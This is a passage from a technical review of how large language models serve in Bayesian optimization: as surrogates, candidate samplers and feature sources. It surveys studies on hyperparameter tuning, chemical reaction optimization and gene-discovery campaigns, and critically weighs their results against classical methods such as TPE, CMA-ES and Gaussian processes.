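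*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the confidence 11 models stated in their answers was too high on average, especially on hard tasks, but too low on the easiest ones. On the 200 multiple-choice questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two models' stated confidence was better calibrated than a human tester's. Larger models and more reasoning generally improved calibration, but newer models weren't always better calibrated, so progress in general ability doesn't guarantee better uncertainty estimates. However, confidence in a multiple-choice answer is only loosely related to the spread of a predicted score.

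Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, studied the situation an optimizer faces, with a few known points and many functions that fit them. For each untested location, they calculated how much the fitting functions disagreed and compared this with the model's uncertainty there. With a neutral prompt, the correlation was often weak or even negative, so a model could be most certain where the functions disagreed most. Warning the model that the points didn't identify a unique function improved the match when it predicted each location in a separate reply, but helped much less when one reply covered all the locations.

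The models' confidence also fell and then recovered as data points arrived one by one. The order of the points affected the final result, whereas a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel ends up with the same uncertainty in any order. Lei and Cooper also ran Bayesian optimization with the models' predictions and found that such differences in prompting changed which candidates the search chose and how well it performed. They tested models such as GPT-4o answering quickly without written reasoning, so newer reasoning models may behave differently. Still, anyone using a language model as a surrogate should treat the prompt's wording as part of the method and keep it fixed when comparing results.

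Further training can improve a model's uncertainty estimates. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) rewarded a model for its sampled predictions as a set rather than individually, and their spread then matched the actual errors more closely. *SemanticOpt* trains its model on records of Bayesian optimization to imitate a classical surrogate by writing a mean and a standard deviation beside each candidate.

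### LLAMBO, component by component

*Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Astorga and colleagues, 2024) presents LLAMBO, a complete optimizer built from prompts to GPT-3.5 and designed for hyperparameter tuning, the choice of settings for a machine-learning program. Liu and colleagues tested each of the language model's three roles separately.

The first is the warm start, in which the model reads a description of the program and its settings, and possibly of the dataset, and suggests five configurations before any evaluation. A Gaussian process or TPE then continues the search. The model's suggestions were better starting points than random ones or those from two methods that spread points evenly, even when the prompt contained nothing about the dataset. Adding dataset information helped further, mostly in the first five trials. The suggestions were usually less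 varied than random ones because the model linked settings to one another.

LLAMBO also uses the language model to predict scores. The prompt lists each past result as a phrase, such as "max_depth is 15", followed by its accuracy, and ends with the new configuration. LLAMBO repeats the query and takes the mean and standard deviation of the replies. When every query listed the examples in the same order, the replies varied too little and the model seemed overconfident. Shuffling the examples for each query widened the spread and made the predictions more accurate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling has no basis in probability theory. The resulting spread measures how much the predictions depend on the order of the examples, which may differ from how uncertain the score is given the data.

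With 5 to 30 past results, LLAMBO's predictions were more accurate than those of a Gaussian process or SMAC, a tuning package that uses a random forest. The Gaussian process had the best-calibrated uncertainties, and LLAMBO's came closer only as the number of past results grew. Replacing the names of the settings with symbols and removing the description made LLAMBO's accuracy and calibration worse.

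The third job is proposing candidates. The prompt gives a target score and the model writes a configuration that might achieve it. When lower scores are better, the target is

target = best − α × (worst − best)

If the best error so far is 0.10 and the worst is 0.30, α = 0.01 gives a target of 0.098, slightly better than the best so far. With α = −0.2, the target is 0.14, which is good but worse than the best. The best single candidate came from α = 0.01, but the average candidate got worse as targets moved beyond the observed scores. Liu and colleagues therefore used −0.2 when they compared the sampler with TPE and random sampling. Its candidates were better than those from either method, especially after only five evaluations. LLAMBO samples several candidates this way, predicts their scores, and evaluates the one with the highest acquisition value.

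To test the whole method, Liu and colleagues left out the warm start and gave every optimizer the same five random points and 25 trials. LLAMBO had the lowest average regret (the remaining distance to the best known score) on 25 public tasks and on another 25 with private or artificial datasets. Its lead over four established tuning packages was largest early on. The private datasets make it unlikely that GPT-3.5 had memorized the answers, though it could still draw on general advice about well-known programs.

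Only part of these results has held up. Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization*, replaced GPT-3.5 with Llama 3.1 70B. The warm start and the candidate sampler again beat the alternatives. In score prediction, however, SMAC was the most accurate and the Gaussian process was the best calibrated, while LLAMBO's intervals were too narrow. Two smaller models often gave unreadable replies or predictions unrelated to the real scores. Whole-run comparisons have also become less favourable to language models. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) cites a tuning test in which CMA-ES and TPE beat optimizers that relied purely on language models.

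Score prediction also takes the most model calls. With ten replies for each of 20 candidates, one step would take 200 calls. *LLINBO* (2025) describes a light version of LLAMBO that skips score prediction and has the model write the next candidate directly. Given the reproduction, a more cautious design would keep the model's candidates and use a Gaussian process to rank them.

### The model as a source of features

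A language model can contribute to a surrogate without writing any numbers. It turns the text it reads into a long list of internal values, which a classical surrogate can use as input variables. The surrogate then supplies the predictions and the uncertainties.

Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at LLMs for Material Discovery*, tested this on molecules for batteries, drugs, lasers and solar cells. Each search chose from a fixed list of molecules, scored by their simulated properties. They fed the features into a surrogate model, either a Gaussian process or a small neural network with a Laplace approximation, which estimates uncertainty by fitting a normal distribution around the network's trained weights. They chose each molecule by Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible function from the surrogate and evaluates the molecule that function ranks highest.

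Features from three general models, including Llama 2 7B, tended to do worse than Morgan fingerprints, which are lists of 1,024 bits that record which chemical fragments a molecule contains. Features from T5-Chem, a language model trained on chemistry, did better than fingerprints. Those from MolFormer, a smaller model trained on more molecules but no ordinary language, did slightly better than T5-Chem's on average. The benefit seems to come more from chemical training data than from skill with language.

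Kristiadi and colleagues also compared this approach with BO-LIFT, an earlier method that has a chat model predict scores from examples in its prompt and uses the variation in its replies as the uncertainty. On a list of 200 battery molecules, BO-LIFT worked much better with GPT-4 than with Llama 2 7B, but T5-Chem with a classical surrogate beat both. A run with GPT-4 cost $12 to $18, while T5-Chem can run on an ordinary graphics card. The comparison covered one small task with 15 steps and five repeats, and GPT-4 is long out of date, so the result doesn't show how current models would compare.

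Kristiadi and colleagues also trained a small set of added weights in the language model after each evaluation to fit the molecules tested so far. This improved most searches for both the general T5 and T5-Chem, although it made T5-Chem worse on solar-cell materials. *Fine-tuning LLMs with variational Bayesian last layer for high-dimensional Bayesian optimization* (2025) also trains the model on search results, but it learns the final layer's uncertainty together with the other weights because a Laplace approximation adds uncertainty only after training.

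A newer design uses the model's written predictions but tests them against real results. In *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026), the surrogate for the expensive objective is

y(x) = ρ₁ × cheap data(x) + ρ₂ × model's prediction(x) + δ(x)

Here the low-fidelity data are easier to obtain but less accurate, and δ is a Gaussian process that models what the other two terms miss. The method fits both weights to the high-fidelity evaluations, which are harder to obtain. If the language model's predictions don't follow the real scores, ρ₂ can fall to zero, or below zero if the two are negatively correlated. The uncertainty comes from the Gaussian process, so it doesn't depend on the language model's own confidence. However, the fitted weights can be far off when there are only a few evaluations, which is also when a search would gain most from the language model's prior knowledge.

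## Can it tune hyperparameters better than standard methods?

Training a neural network sets its weights, but somebody has to choose many other settings before training starts. These include the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, the number of layers, and the batch size, which is how many examples the network processes at once. Researchers call such settings hyperparameters. To evaluate a configuration λ, the software trains the model with it and then measures the error on validation data, which played no part in the training:

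w*(λ) = the weights w with the lowest training error under λ

λ* = the configuration λ for which w*(λ) has the lowest validation error

Every λ needs its own training run, so evaluations are expensive and budgets are small.

Hyperparameter tuning should suit a language model because researchers have written a great deal about hyperparameters, by name, in papers, tutorials and public code. A model trained on this text can suggest a learning rate of 0.001 before receiving any results, while random search and TPE normally start with values from anywhere in the allowed range. But a person can give a classical method the same head start by supplying a good default configuration, and whether a study does so has a large effect on its result.

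Zhang, Desai and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of direct proposal in *Using Large Language Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*. They tuned four standard kinds of model on eight datasets, with two to five hyperparameters each. With 10 evaluations, GPT-4 Turbo beat random search on 81% of the 32 tasks, while two versions of Bayesian optimization did so on 56% and 50%. The gap was smaller with 30 evaluations, when the better of two GPT-4 Turbo prompts beat random search on 91% of tasks and Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process did so on 84%. The tasks were small, and the language models are now obsolete.

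### Nine methods on one task

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe et al., 2026) compared nine methods on a harder problem. It used autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model of about 50 million parameters. Each trial trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, then measures the average number of bits it needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower scores are better. Every method started from Karpathy's settings, which score about 0.991, and had 24 hours of training time, enough for roughly 300 trials. The time the language models took to reply didn't count toward this limit. Each method ran three times with different random seeds.

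A program extracted 14 hyperparameters from the training script, including the number of layers, two batch sizes, four learning rates and the pattern of attention across layers. The researchers set the allowed ranges by hand. Eight of the nine methods searched this fixed space:

- TPE, CMA-ES, random search and SMAC.
- Two versions of LLAMBO, the optimizer that prompts a language model for both candidates and score predictions.
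- A fixed-space agent, which reads the history and writes the next configuration directly.
- Centaur, a hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model.

The ninth method, a code-editing agent, could change anything in the training script. Ferreira and colleagues ran the main experiments on Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, and switched off its reasoning mode. They also ran Centaur and the code-editing agent with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

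The table gives the average final score, its standard deviation over three runs, and the share of trials that ran out of memory. Spread is the average standard deviation of the numerical settings across successful trials, with each setting's range scaled to 1.

| Method | Score | Standard deviation | Out of memory | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% | 0.138 |
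| Centaur, 27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% | 0.115 |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% | 0.196 |
| Code editing, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% | – |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% | 0.238 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% | 0.158 |
| Code editing, 27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% | – |
| LLAMBO, as published | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% | 0.252 |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% | 0.273 |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% | 0.251 |
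| Fixed-space agent, 27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% | 0.035 |

Among the methods that searched the 14 settings, the classical optimizers clearly beat those that relied on the language model alone. TPE improved on Karpathy's settings by about 0.014, while the fixed-space agent improved on them by less than 0.001. Three runs are enough to establish differences this large. For example, TPE's lead over random search is roughly five times its standard error.

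Three runs are too few to rank the leading methods. The CMA-ES runs finished at 0.9741, about 0.9785 and 0.9829, so a single lucky or unlucky run could move CMA-ES several places. TPE and code editing with Opus 4.6 are tied, since they differ by 0.0002, about a tenth of TPE's standard deviation, although Ferreira and colleagues describe code editing as falling short. More runs would not show how the methods compare on other tasks.

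The study also did not test the strongest models at proposing configurations on their own in the fixed space. Opus 4.6 only edited code and took part in Centaur. The finding that direct proposal performed worse therefore covers only small and mid-sized models that answered without extended reasoning.

### What the memory failures reveal

Training crashes when the network has too many layers or the batch is too large for the GPU's memory. The software gave each crash a score of 100, far worse than any real result. CMA-ES and TPE soon moved away from the settings that caused crashes. The prompts for the published version of LLAMBO included the failed trials and a warning about deep models and large batches, but it still ran out of memory in 48% of trials, compared with 56% for random search, which doesn't use past results.

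Only the 48% is relevant to whether language models use the history poorly. Ferreira and colleagues count the Optuna version's 61% as further evidence that they do, but by their own comparison of the two versions, the Optuna version hid failed trials from the model, so the model had no crashes to learn from.

Even that figure may partly reflect the penalty. LLAMBO calculates a target score for new candidates from the best and worst scores so far. If a crash counted as the worst score, then with a best score of 0.98 and α = 0.01, the target would be 0.98 − 0.01 × 99.02, or about −0.01. No candidate could reach that target, because a language model can't encode text in a negative number of bits.

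The crashes probably didn't cause LLAMBO's poor scores directly, since SMAC crashed in 36% of its trials and still scored 0.9778. A crash also takes less than 30 seconds, while a successful trial takes five minutes. The published version of LLAMBO averaged 496 trials, of which about 258 succeeded. TPE averaged about 282 successful trials, so LLAMBO had almost as many useful results but made much less progress with them. LLAMBO's spread and final score were close to those of random search.

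The fixed-space agent had the opposite fault of hardly moving from Karpathy's settings. Those settings were known to fit in memory, so it almost never ran out. Its spread was about an eighth of random search's. When the agent used a model of only 0.8 billion parameters, it scored 0.9908 and its successful trials varied just as little, but 16% of its trials ran out of memory. Language models also searched narrowly on functions without meaningful variables. Here the starting point was already good, so staying close to it looked sensible and gained almost nothing.

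Stronger models seem to handle memory better. When agents edited code, 19% of trials ran out of memory with the 0.8-billion-parameter model, 12% with the 27-billion-parameter model and 5% with Opus 4.6.

### How Centaur shares control

CMA-ES learns which settings work on the task but has no idea what they mean. A language model has the opposite problem. Centaur combines them as follows:

1. CMA-ES draws a configuration from its Gaussian distribution.
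2. In a random 30% of trials, the software shows the language model this proposal, together with the distribution's mean, step size and covariance matrix, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials.
3. The model can keep the proposal or replace it. The 27B model replaced it every time, and the 0.8B model did so 95% of the time.
4. The software trains the small model with the resulting configuration.
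5. CMA-ES updates its distribution with the result, whether the configuration was its own or the language model's.

In one trial, CMA-ES proposed full attention in every layer, a batch size of 61 and a learning rate of 0.208 for one group of weights. The language model changed these to short-range attention, 64 and 0.3. Short-range attention saves memory, and GPUs work well with powers of two such as 64, but neither fact is built into CMA-ES. The changed configuration scored 0.9837, the best result in that run up to that point.

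Ferreira and colleagues conclude that this kind of knowledge explains Centaur's success, but some of their results don't fit that explanation well. In the same run, the language model chose 88 of 275 configurations and produced 6 of the 24 improvements, a success rate of 7%, against 10% for CMA-ES's own proposals. Centaur also did as well with the 0.8B model (0.9766) as with the 27B model (0.9763), although the larger one should know more about training transformers. The small model may have helped mainly by pulling the search back towards the five best configurations in its prompt. Replacing it with a simple rule that does the same would test this.

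The size of the advantage is uncertain too. With the 27B model, Centaur leads TPE by only 0.0005. With Opus 4.6, it leads TPE by 0.0029 and CMA-ES by 0.0046, but both gaps are slightly less than two standard errors. However, Centaur had a better average than CMA-ES alone with all four language models tested over the full budget, and its results varied less between runs.

The evidence for limiting the language model's share is stronger. When it chose 80% of the configurations, the score worsened to 0.9849 with the 0.8B model and 0.9902 with the 27B model, which is worse than random search. Shares between 10% and 50% gave scores from 0.9744 to 0.9768. With only two or three runs for each share, there is no reason to prefer one of them.

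Redko and colleagues tested Centaur on five-variable functions whose variables had no meaning, using gpt-oss-120b as the language model. After 50 evaluations, Centaur and CMA-ES had beaten the plain language model equally often. Centaur covered 48% of the search space, CMA-ES 41% and the plain model 12%. The hybrid kept the wide search of CMA-ES, but the language model added no visible benefit without names to interpret. For tasks with meaningful settings, *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* reports substantially better results than Centaur's for Sara, an agent that can reconfigure a Bayesian optimizer during the search.

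### Five tries on thirty projects

*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested much shorter searches on 30 public research projects, ranging from image recognition to forecasting. After a baseline run, each method had five tries, most with about a tenth of the project's original training budget. The agents could read the training logs and a task description that included a target, usually the result reported in the original paper. The classical methods received only configurations and scores.

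The benchmark scores a result by how much of the gap between baseline and target it closes:

(result − baseline) / (target − baseline)

On one task with a baseline accuracy of 83.5% and a target of 85.1%, GPT-5.5 finished at 84.4%. It gained 0.9 of the 1.6 percentage points between baseline and target, for a score of 0.56. Scores below −1 count as −1, and scores above 1 count as 1.

The main ranking uses the fifth try, even if an earlier one was better. Huai and colleagues also report the best of the five. The BOHB variant in the table is a classical method that mostly modifies the best earlier configurations.

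| Method | Fifth try | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 0.469 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.175 | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 0.195 |
| BOHB variant | 0.018 | 0.291 |
| Random search | −0.034 | 0.325 |
| TPE | −0.113 | 0.298 |

The best of five tries is a fairer measure than the fifth, because random search's fifth try is just another random configuration, and nobody would choose it over a better one found earlier. By that measure, random search beat 10 of the 12 agents. GPT-5.5's lead over random search is well within the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far ahead, but Huai and colleagues ran it only once. TPE did no better than random search, but it had at most five results to learn from.

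Huai and colleagues also hid the results of the tries from Qwen3-32B, leaving it only the baseline result. Its score on the fifth try was 0.052, compared with 0.148 when it could see the results, and it was lower in all seven research areas. The model therefore made some use of its feedback. But an agent that sees its results can return to its best configuration on the fifth try, so the ablation doesn't show that feedback led to better new configurations. Llama 3.1 8B failed even to return to its best configuration on the task with the 85.1% target, where it reached 85.0% on its first try and finished at 81.0%.

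### Are good settings recalled from published work?

The projects in AgentHPOBench are public, and so are many of the settings behind their reported results. A model could reach the target by remembering those settings, or just by knowing general conventions, such as typical learning rates, that would also help on new projects. Both kinds of recall are legitimate advantages in practice, but neither is evidence that the model searches well.

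In some systems, the good start comes from a fixed default configuration rather than the language model. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, examined a loop that, like earlier ones, evaluates such a default before its first call to the model. On eight tabular datasets, the default, a random forest with 100 trees, had an average cross-validation accuracy of 88.7%. The first configurations from random search and TPE averaged 83.7% and 86.7%, which made the language model seem to start much better than either method.

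Claude Haiku 4.5's own proposals then added only 0.40 points over the rest of the 12-evaluation budget, and nothing on separate test data. Starting from the same default, random search trailed the model by 0.20 points after two evaluations but led by 0.37 after twelve.

Rodrigues and colleagues recommend giving classical search a good default and leaving out the language model, but their results with stronger models favor classical search less clearly. Claude Sonnet 4.6's first proposal raised the accuracy to 89.6%, about what TPE reached after 12 evaluations without the default. On test data, however, the seven models in the study differed clearly on only one dataset, which involves recognizing types of vehicle. Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max reached 82.0% on it, close to random search's 82.4%, while the other five stayed between 73% and 75%, near the default. Prior knowledge seems to have kept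 those five from finding better settings.

The best result for direct proposal comes from *Prior or Feedback?* (Chan and Mora Jimenez, 2026), which gave no method a default configuration. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose 12 settings for adapting a neural operator, a network that predicts how a physical system evolves. On separate test data, the model beat random search in all 36 runs and TPE in 35, with 20 trials per run. Its typical first proposal was better than 91.7% of random configurations.

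Those first proposals look like general conventions rather than settings worked out for each problem. In a separate test, Chan and Mora Jimenez collected 180 first proposals using prompts that described one of two equations. The allowed learning rates ran from 0.00001 to 0.01, but the model proposed only four values. Changing the equation moved the median learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.001 and hardly affected the other settings.

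The model also responded to results. When Chan and Mora Jimenez shuffled the scores among earlier configurations, the change in its next proposal was about as large as switching one categorical setting, such as the type of loss. Rewriting the same scores in scientific notation had no such effect. This shows that the scores influenced the proposal, but not that they improved it. The model also received training curves, which TPE did not.

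Prior knowledge was much more useful in the neural-operator study than in the work of Ferreira and colleagues, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. On autoresearch, every method began with an expert's settings and had about 300 trials to improve on them, so a model that knew good conventional values had little to add. In the neural-operator study, TPE spent 5 of its 20 trials on random configurations, while the language model started with a configuration close to the best. Starting TPE from the language model's first proposal would show how much of the lead comes from the starting point and how much from the later search.

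### When the agent can rewrite the program

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on autoresearch with different goals. It sets nine efficiency targets, such as minimizing model size, memory or training time, while requiring a score below 1.05 bits per byte. Each search had 100 experiments. Six kinds of code-editing agent using Claude Opus 5 all beat TPE on all nine targets. When minimizing model size from a starting point of 50.3 million parameters, the best agent reached 13.2 million and TPE reached 26.4 million. With GPT-6 Astra, most agents also beat TPE, but two of the six ended with larger models than TPE's.

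TPE could only adjust a preset list of hyperparameters, while the agents could redesign the network. For example, they found a way to save parameters by storing a single layer's weights and applying them eight times, which no setting on TPE's list allowed. The comparison is therefore evidence that the agents benefited from expanding the search space, not that they chose better values within it. This didn't require an elaborate system, since an agent that made one change at a time and kept it only if it helped came second overall with both models, ahead of several systems that used populations of programs or trees of hypotheses.

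## In chemistry and biology, does it learn from results or rely on prior knowledge?

Language models should suit laboratory experiments for much the same reasons as hyperparameter tuning. Only a few experiments can be run, and a model trained on the scientific literature may already be able to suggest catalysts that usually work. It is harder to tell whether the model then learns from the results. Good first guesses may be enough for a well-known reaction, but an unfamiliar one requires the optimizer to revise its suggestions when the results contradict its predictions.

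### Reactions with known answers

MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, compared 18 language models with Bayesian optimization on six datasets. Chemists had already measured every combination of options in each dataset, so software could look up the result of a proposed experiment instead of running it.

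| Reaction | Options | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Suzuki coupling, conversion | 8 halides, 10 boronates, 12 sets of conditions | 960 |
| Suzuki coupling, yield | 4 electrophiles, 3 nucleophiles, 7 bases, 11 ligands, 4 solvents | 3,696 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig | 3 bases, 4 ligands, 16 halides, 24 additives | 4,608 |
| Reductive amination | 16 substrates, 3 amounts of acid, 4 amounts of a titanium reagent, 2 solvents, 2 concentrations | 768 |
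| Amide coupling | 3 acids, 3 amines, 72 sets of conditions | 648 |
| Chan–Lam coupling | 10 sulfonamides, 2 boronic acids, 4 copper catalysts, 4 solvents, 6 bases | 1,920 |

For five datasets, there is one goal, either a high yield or a high conversion (the share of the starting material that reacts). For the Chan–Lam dataset, there are two, a high yield of the desired product and a low yield of a by-product. This dataset also has about three measurements for each combination, which sometimes differ.

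Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each supplied six of the models. The prompt listed all the options and earlier results, with instructions to analyse trends, form a hypothesis and explain the next choice. The Bayesian optimizer used a Gaussian process. Its six variants combined three acquisition functions with two ways of representing the chemicals, as unrelated categories or by their calculated molecular properties. Every method ran 20 campaigns of 20 experiments on each dataset.

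The language models beat Bayesian optimization most clearly on the Buchwald–Hartwig and reductive amination datasets, where models from Anthropic and OpenAI had an effect size above 0.5. The effect size is the chance that a random campaign by the model beats a random campaign by its rival, minus the chance that it loses, so 0.5 could mean that the model wins 75% of such pairings and loses 25%. Bayesian optimization did well on both Suzuki datasets, and on some datasets it significantly beat many of the language models.

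On Suzuki conversion, random search typically reached about 100%, which left almost no room for improvement. This happens when good combinations are common. If one combination in ten were excellent, 20 random tries would find at least one 88% of the time.

Bayesian optimization kept its lead on the Chan–Lam dataset when MacKnight and colleagues scored each combination by its worst measurement. With the average measurement, some language models matched Bayesian optimization, and with the best measurement, several beat it. MacKnight and colleagues suspect that the models give too much weight to a single good result. Several models improved when the prompt included the paper that had reported the dataset, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then beat Bayesian optimization. But that paper is about finding the best conditions for the same reactions, so the models may have taken the answer from it.

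The models wasted some of their 20 experiments. The software didn't always keep them to the listed options, and an invalid proposal used up an experiment without producing a score. They also repeated experiments, which the prompt prohibited but the software didn't prevent. Bayesian optimization and random search never did. Models that often repeated themselves tended to settle early on poor conditions. A simple check would prevent repeats, so the results probably understate what these models could do with better software.

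The datasets also favour prior knowledge because all six let the optimizer choose the starting materials as well as the conditions. A chemist usually has a particular molecule to make, but a model could get a high yield here by picking ingredients known to react easily. Independent replication would be valuable, since MacKnight and the senior researcher, Gabe Gomes, co-founded a consultancy that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic gave them free use of its models for their work.

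### Varied choices and memorized answers

To compare search strategies, MacKnight and colleagues measured how evenly each campaign used the available options. If an ingredient has n options and a campaign chooses option j in a share pⱼ of its experiments, the normalized entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ) / log₂ n

With four solvents and 20 experiments, using each solvent five times gives H = 1. Using two of them ten times each gives 0.5, and using only one gives 0. The score for a campaign is the average over all ingredients and conditions.

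The language models had higher entropy than Bayesian optimization on most datasets. This doesn't necessarily contradict the narrow searches that Redko and colleagues observed on numerical functions, because entropy depends on how often each option appears, not on which combinations the campaign has covered. Entropy also doesn't measure learning. A model that worked through a varied list of textbook conditions while ignoring the results would have high entropy and, on a well-known reaction, a good final score.

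MacKnight and colleagues argue that the models used general chemical knowledge instead of remembering the datasets, but their evidence is only partly convincing. They point to the amide coupling data, on which the models did well even though the data were probably published too recently to be in their training data. However, the data come from a preprint with a 2024 identifier, and the study included models released in 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4. Even if no model had seen the table, amide coupling is one of the most thoroughly studied reactions in medicinal chemistry, so the literature has plenty of advice on which reagents to use. The other five datasets were older or, in the case of the Chan–Lam data, harder for the models.

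A stronger test would hide the names of the chemicals, as *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) does to separate the effects of memorized data, chemical knowledge and search strategy. Success that came from memorization or general knowledge would not show that a model had learned anything from its 20 experiments.

### Shuffling the results

The permuted-feedback test checks whether a model learns from results or relies on prior knowledge. The experimenter runs the same search twice, once with the true history in the prompt and once with the results shuffled among the candidates. For example, if gene A had an effect and genes B, C and D did not, the shuffled prompt might list the effect under gene C. It would still contain the same genes, the same number of successes and the same amount of text, but would no longer show which gene had which result.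 Both runs are scored on true successes. If the search does just as well with shuffled results, the true results weren't helping.

A third run without any results makes the test more informative, because a model that does worse with shuffled results than with none must have acted on the false information. However, the test measures only whether results improve the outcome, and a model could react strongly to its results without choosing any better.

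*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) applied the test to BioDiscoveryAgent, a 2024 system in which a language model chooses genes for experiments. Biologists switch off one gene at a time and measure the effect, for example on the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. A gene whose effect exceeds a threshold is a hit. Each of the five datasets covers more than 18,000 genes and contains between 654 and 943 hits. The agent could test 128 genes in each of five rounds, or about 3.5% of the genes in a dataset.

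The table shows the average number of hits over five runs.

| Dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, true results | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shuffled | Llama 3.1 8B, true results | Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 39.4 | 37.0 | 23.8 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 | 44.0 | 51.0 | 26.0 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 | 32.4 | 31.6 | 35.0 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 | 23.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
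| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 | 43.6 | 45.0 | 34.6 |

Across the five datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 265 hits when given true results and 270 when given shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B also found slightly more with shuffled results. Claude's large lead over random choice on IL2 and IFNG must therefore have come from prior knowledge about genes. Five runs are too few to rule out a small benefit from feedback, but a large one should have been visible.

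Gupta and colleagues also tested whether a classical method could learn more from the same experiments. They used the language models' internal values for each gene as features for a Gaussian process and for Linear UCB, which fits a linear model and picks genes by their upper confidence bounds. Their claim that classical methods consistently beat the agent overstates the result. With Llama's features, the Gaussian process found 147.8 hits on IL2 but found fewer than random choice did on each of the other four datasets. Linear UCB beat the Llama agent on three of the five, so a laboratory would have had to know in advance which method to use.

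### Letting the model choose only the neighbourhood

Gupta and colleagues then built a hybrid method, LLMNN (LLM-guided nearest neighbour), which requires less learning from the language model. In each round, the model names five genes as centres, and the software fills the rest of the batch with the untested genes most similar to them, based on a separate set of gene features. The software also tracks which genes have been tested, so it can't repeat an experiment. The method relies on similar genes having similar effects.

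In the table, "agent" means BioDiscoveryAgent with a tool for finding similar genes, and both the agent and LLMNN use Claude 4 Sonnet. The LLMNN row gives results for the version that answers without written explanations.

| Method | IL2 | IFNG | Carnevale | Sanchez | Sanchez Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.8 | 26.0 | 35.0 | 32.2 | 34.6 |
| Gaussian process | 139.0 | 24.0 | 20.4 | 24.6 | 33.0 |
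| Agent | 65.2 | 83.6 | 38.6 | 45.8 | 60.0 |
| Linear UCB | 110.0 | 98.0 | 51.0 | 75.0 | 87.0 |
| LLMNN, random centres | 76.0 | 53.6 | 44.6 | 36.8 | 29.4 |
| LLMNN | 179.4 | 95.2 | 68.2 | 63.6 | 47.2 |

The case for classical methods is stronger here, since Linear UCB beat the agent on all five datasets. LLMNN clearly beat Linear UCB on two datasets, clearly lost on two and was almost level on IFNG. Replacing the model's centres with random genes reduced LLMNN's hits by between a third and more than half, so the model's choice of neighbourhood mattered, though that choice could have come entirely from prior knowledge.

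The hybrid was less successful with molecules, where the aim was to find those in the top 10% for a property. With Claude 4 Sonnet, it found 60.6 molecules with high water solubility, compared with 76 for Linear UCB, and 173.3 with high ionization energy, compared with 283. It beat Linear UCB only on the smallest dataset, where it found 43.6 molecules to Linear UCB's 39. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the number of possible molecules, which limits a model's prior knowledge of any particular one. They left BioDiscoveryAgent out of this comparison because it proposed so many molecules outside the library that filling a batch would have taken many retries.

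### A newer model that benefits from results

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) at the biotechnology company Owkin reached a different conclusion with newer models in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* They used data from Cell Painting, which stains cells with fluorescent dyes so that software can measure thousands of features in microscope images. A gene is a hit if switching it off significantly changes a chosen feature, such as the brightness of the nucleus. The team picked ten features and gave the agent one campaign for each, with ten rounds of 100 genes from a library of about 8,000. They repeated every campaign ten times.

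The table gives the average number of hits per campaign.

| Information in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Shuffled results | – | 18.4 |
| True results | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| True results, other image features and a list of hypotheses | – | 31.4 |

Random choice found 11.0 hits. Sonnet 4.6 found more hits with true results than with no results on all ten features, although the gain ranged from 1.5 to 26.1 hits. If feedback made no difference, all ten changes would go in the same direction about 0.2% of the time.

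Shuffled results helped the agent no more than having no results, and on some features they made it perform worse. On one of the hardest features, the agent found 12.8 hits without results and 7.6 with shuffled ones. Wainrib and colleagues explain that false hits led the agent to spend its budget on the wrong families of genes.

One run shows how the agent used true results. In round six, a gene called KLK4 was a hit. In round eight, the agent tested ten other members of the KLK family and found three more hits. This approach was not always as successful. After TAF1 was a hit in round one, the agent tested 14 other TAF genes in round two and found only one hit. By the end, this run had found 35 of the 152 possible hits, compared with 28 in a run where the agent was not shown results.

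### How much did the prompt do?

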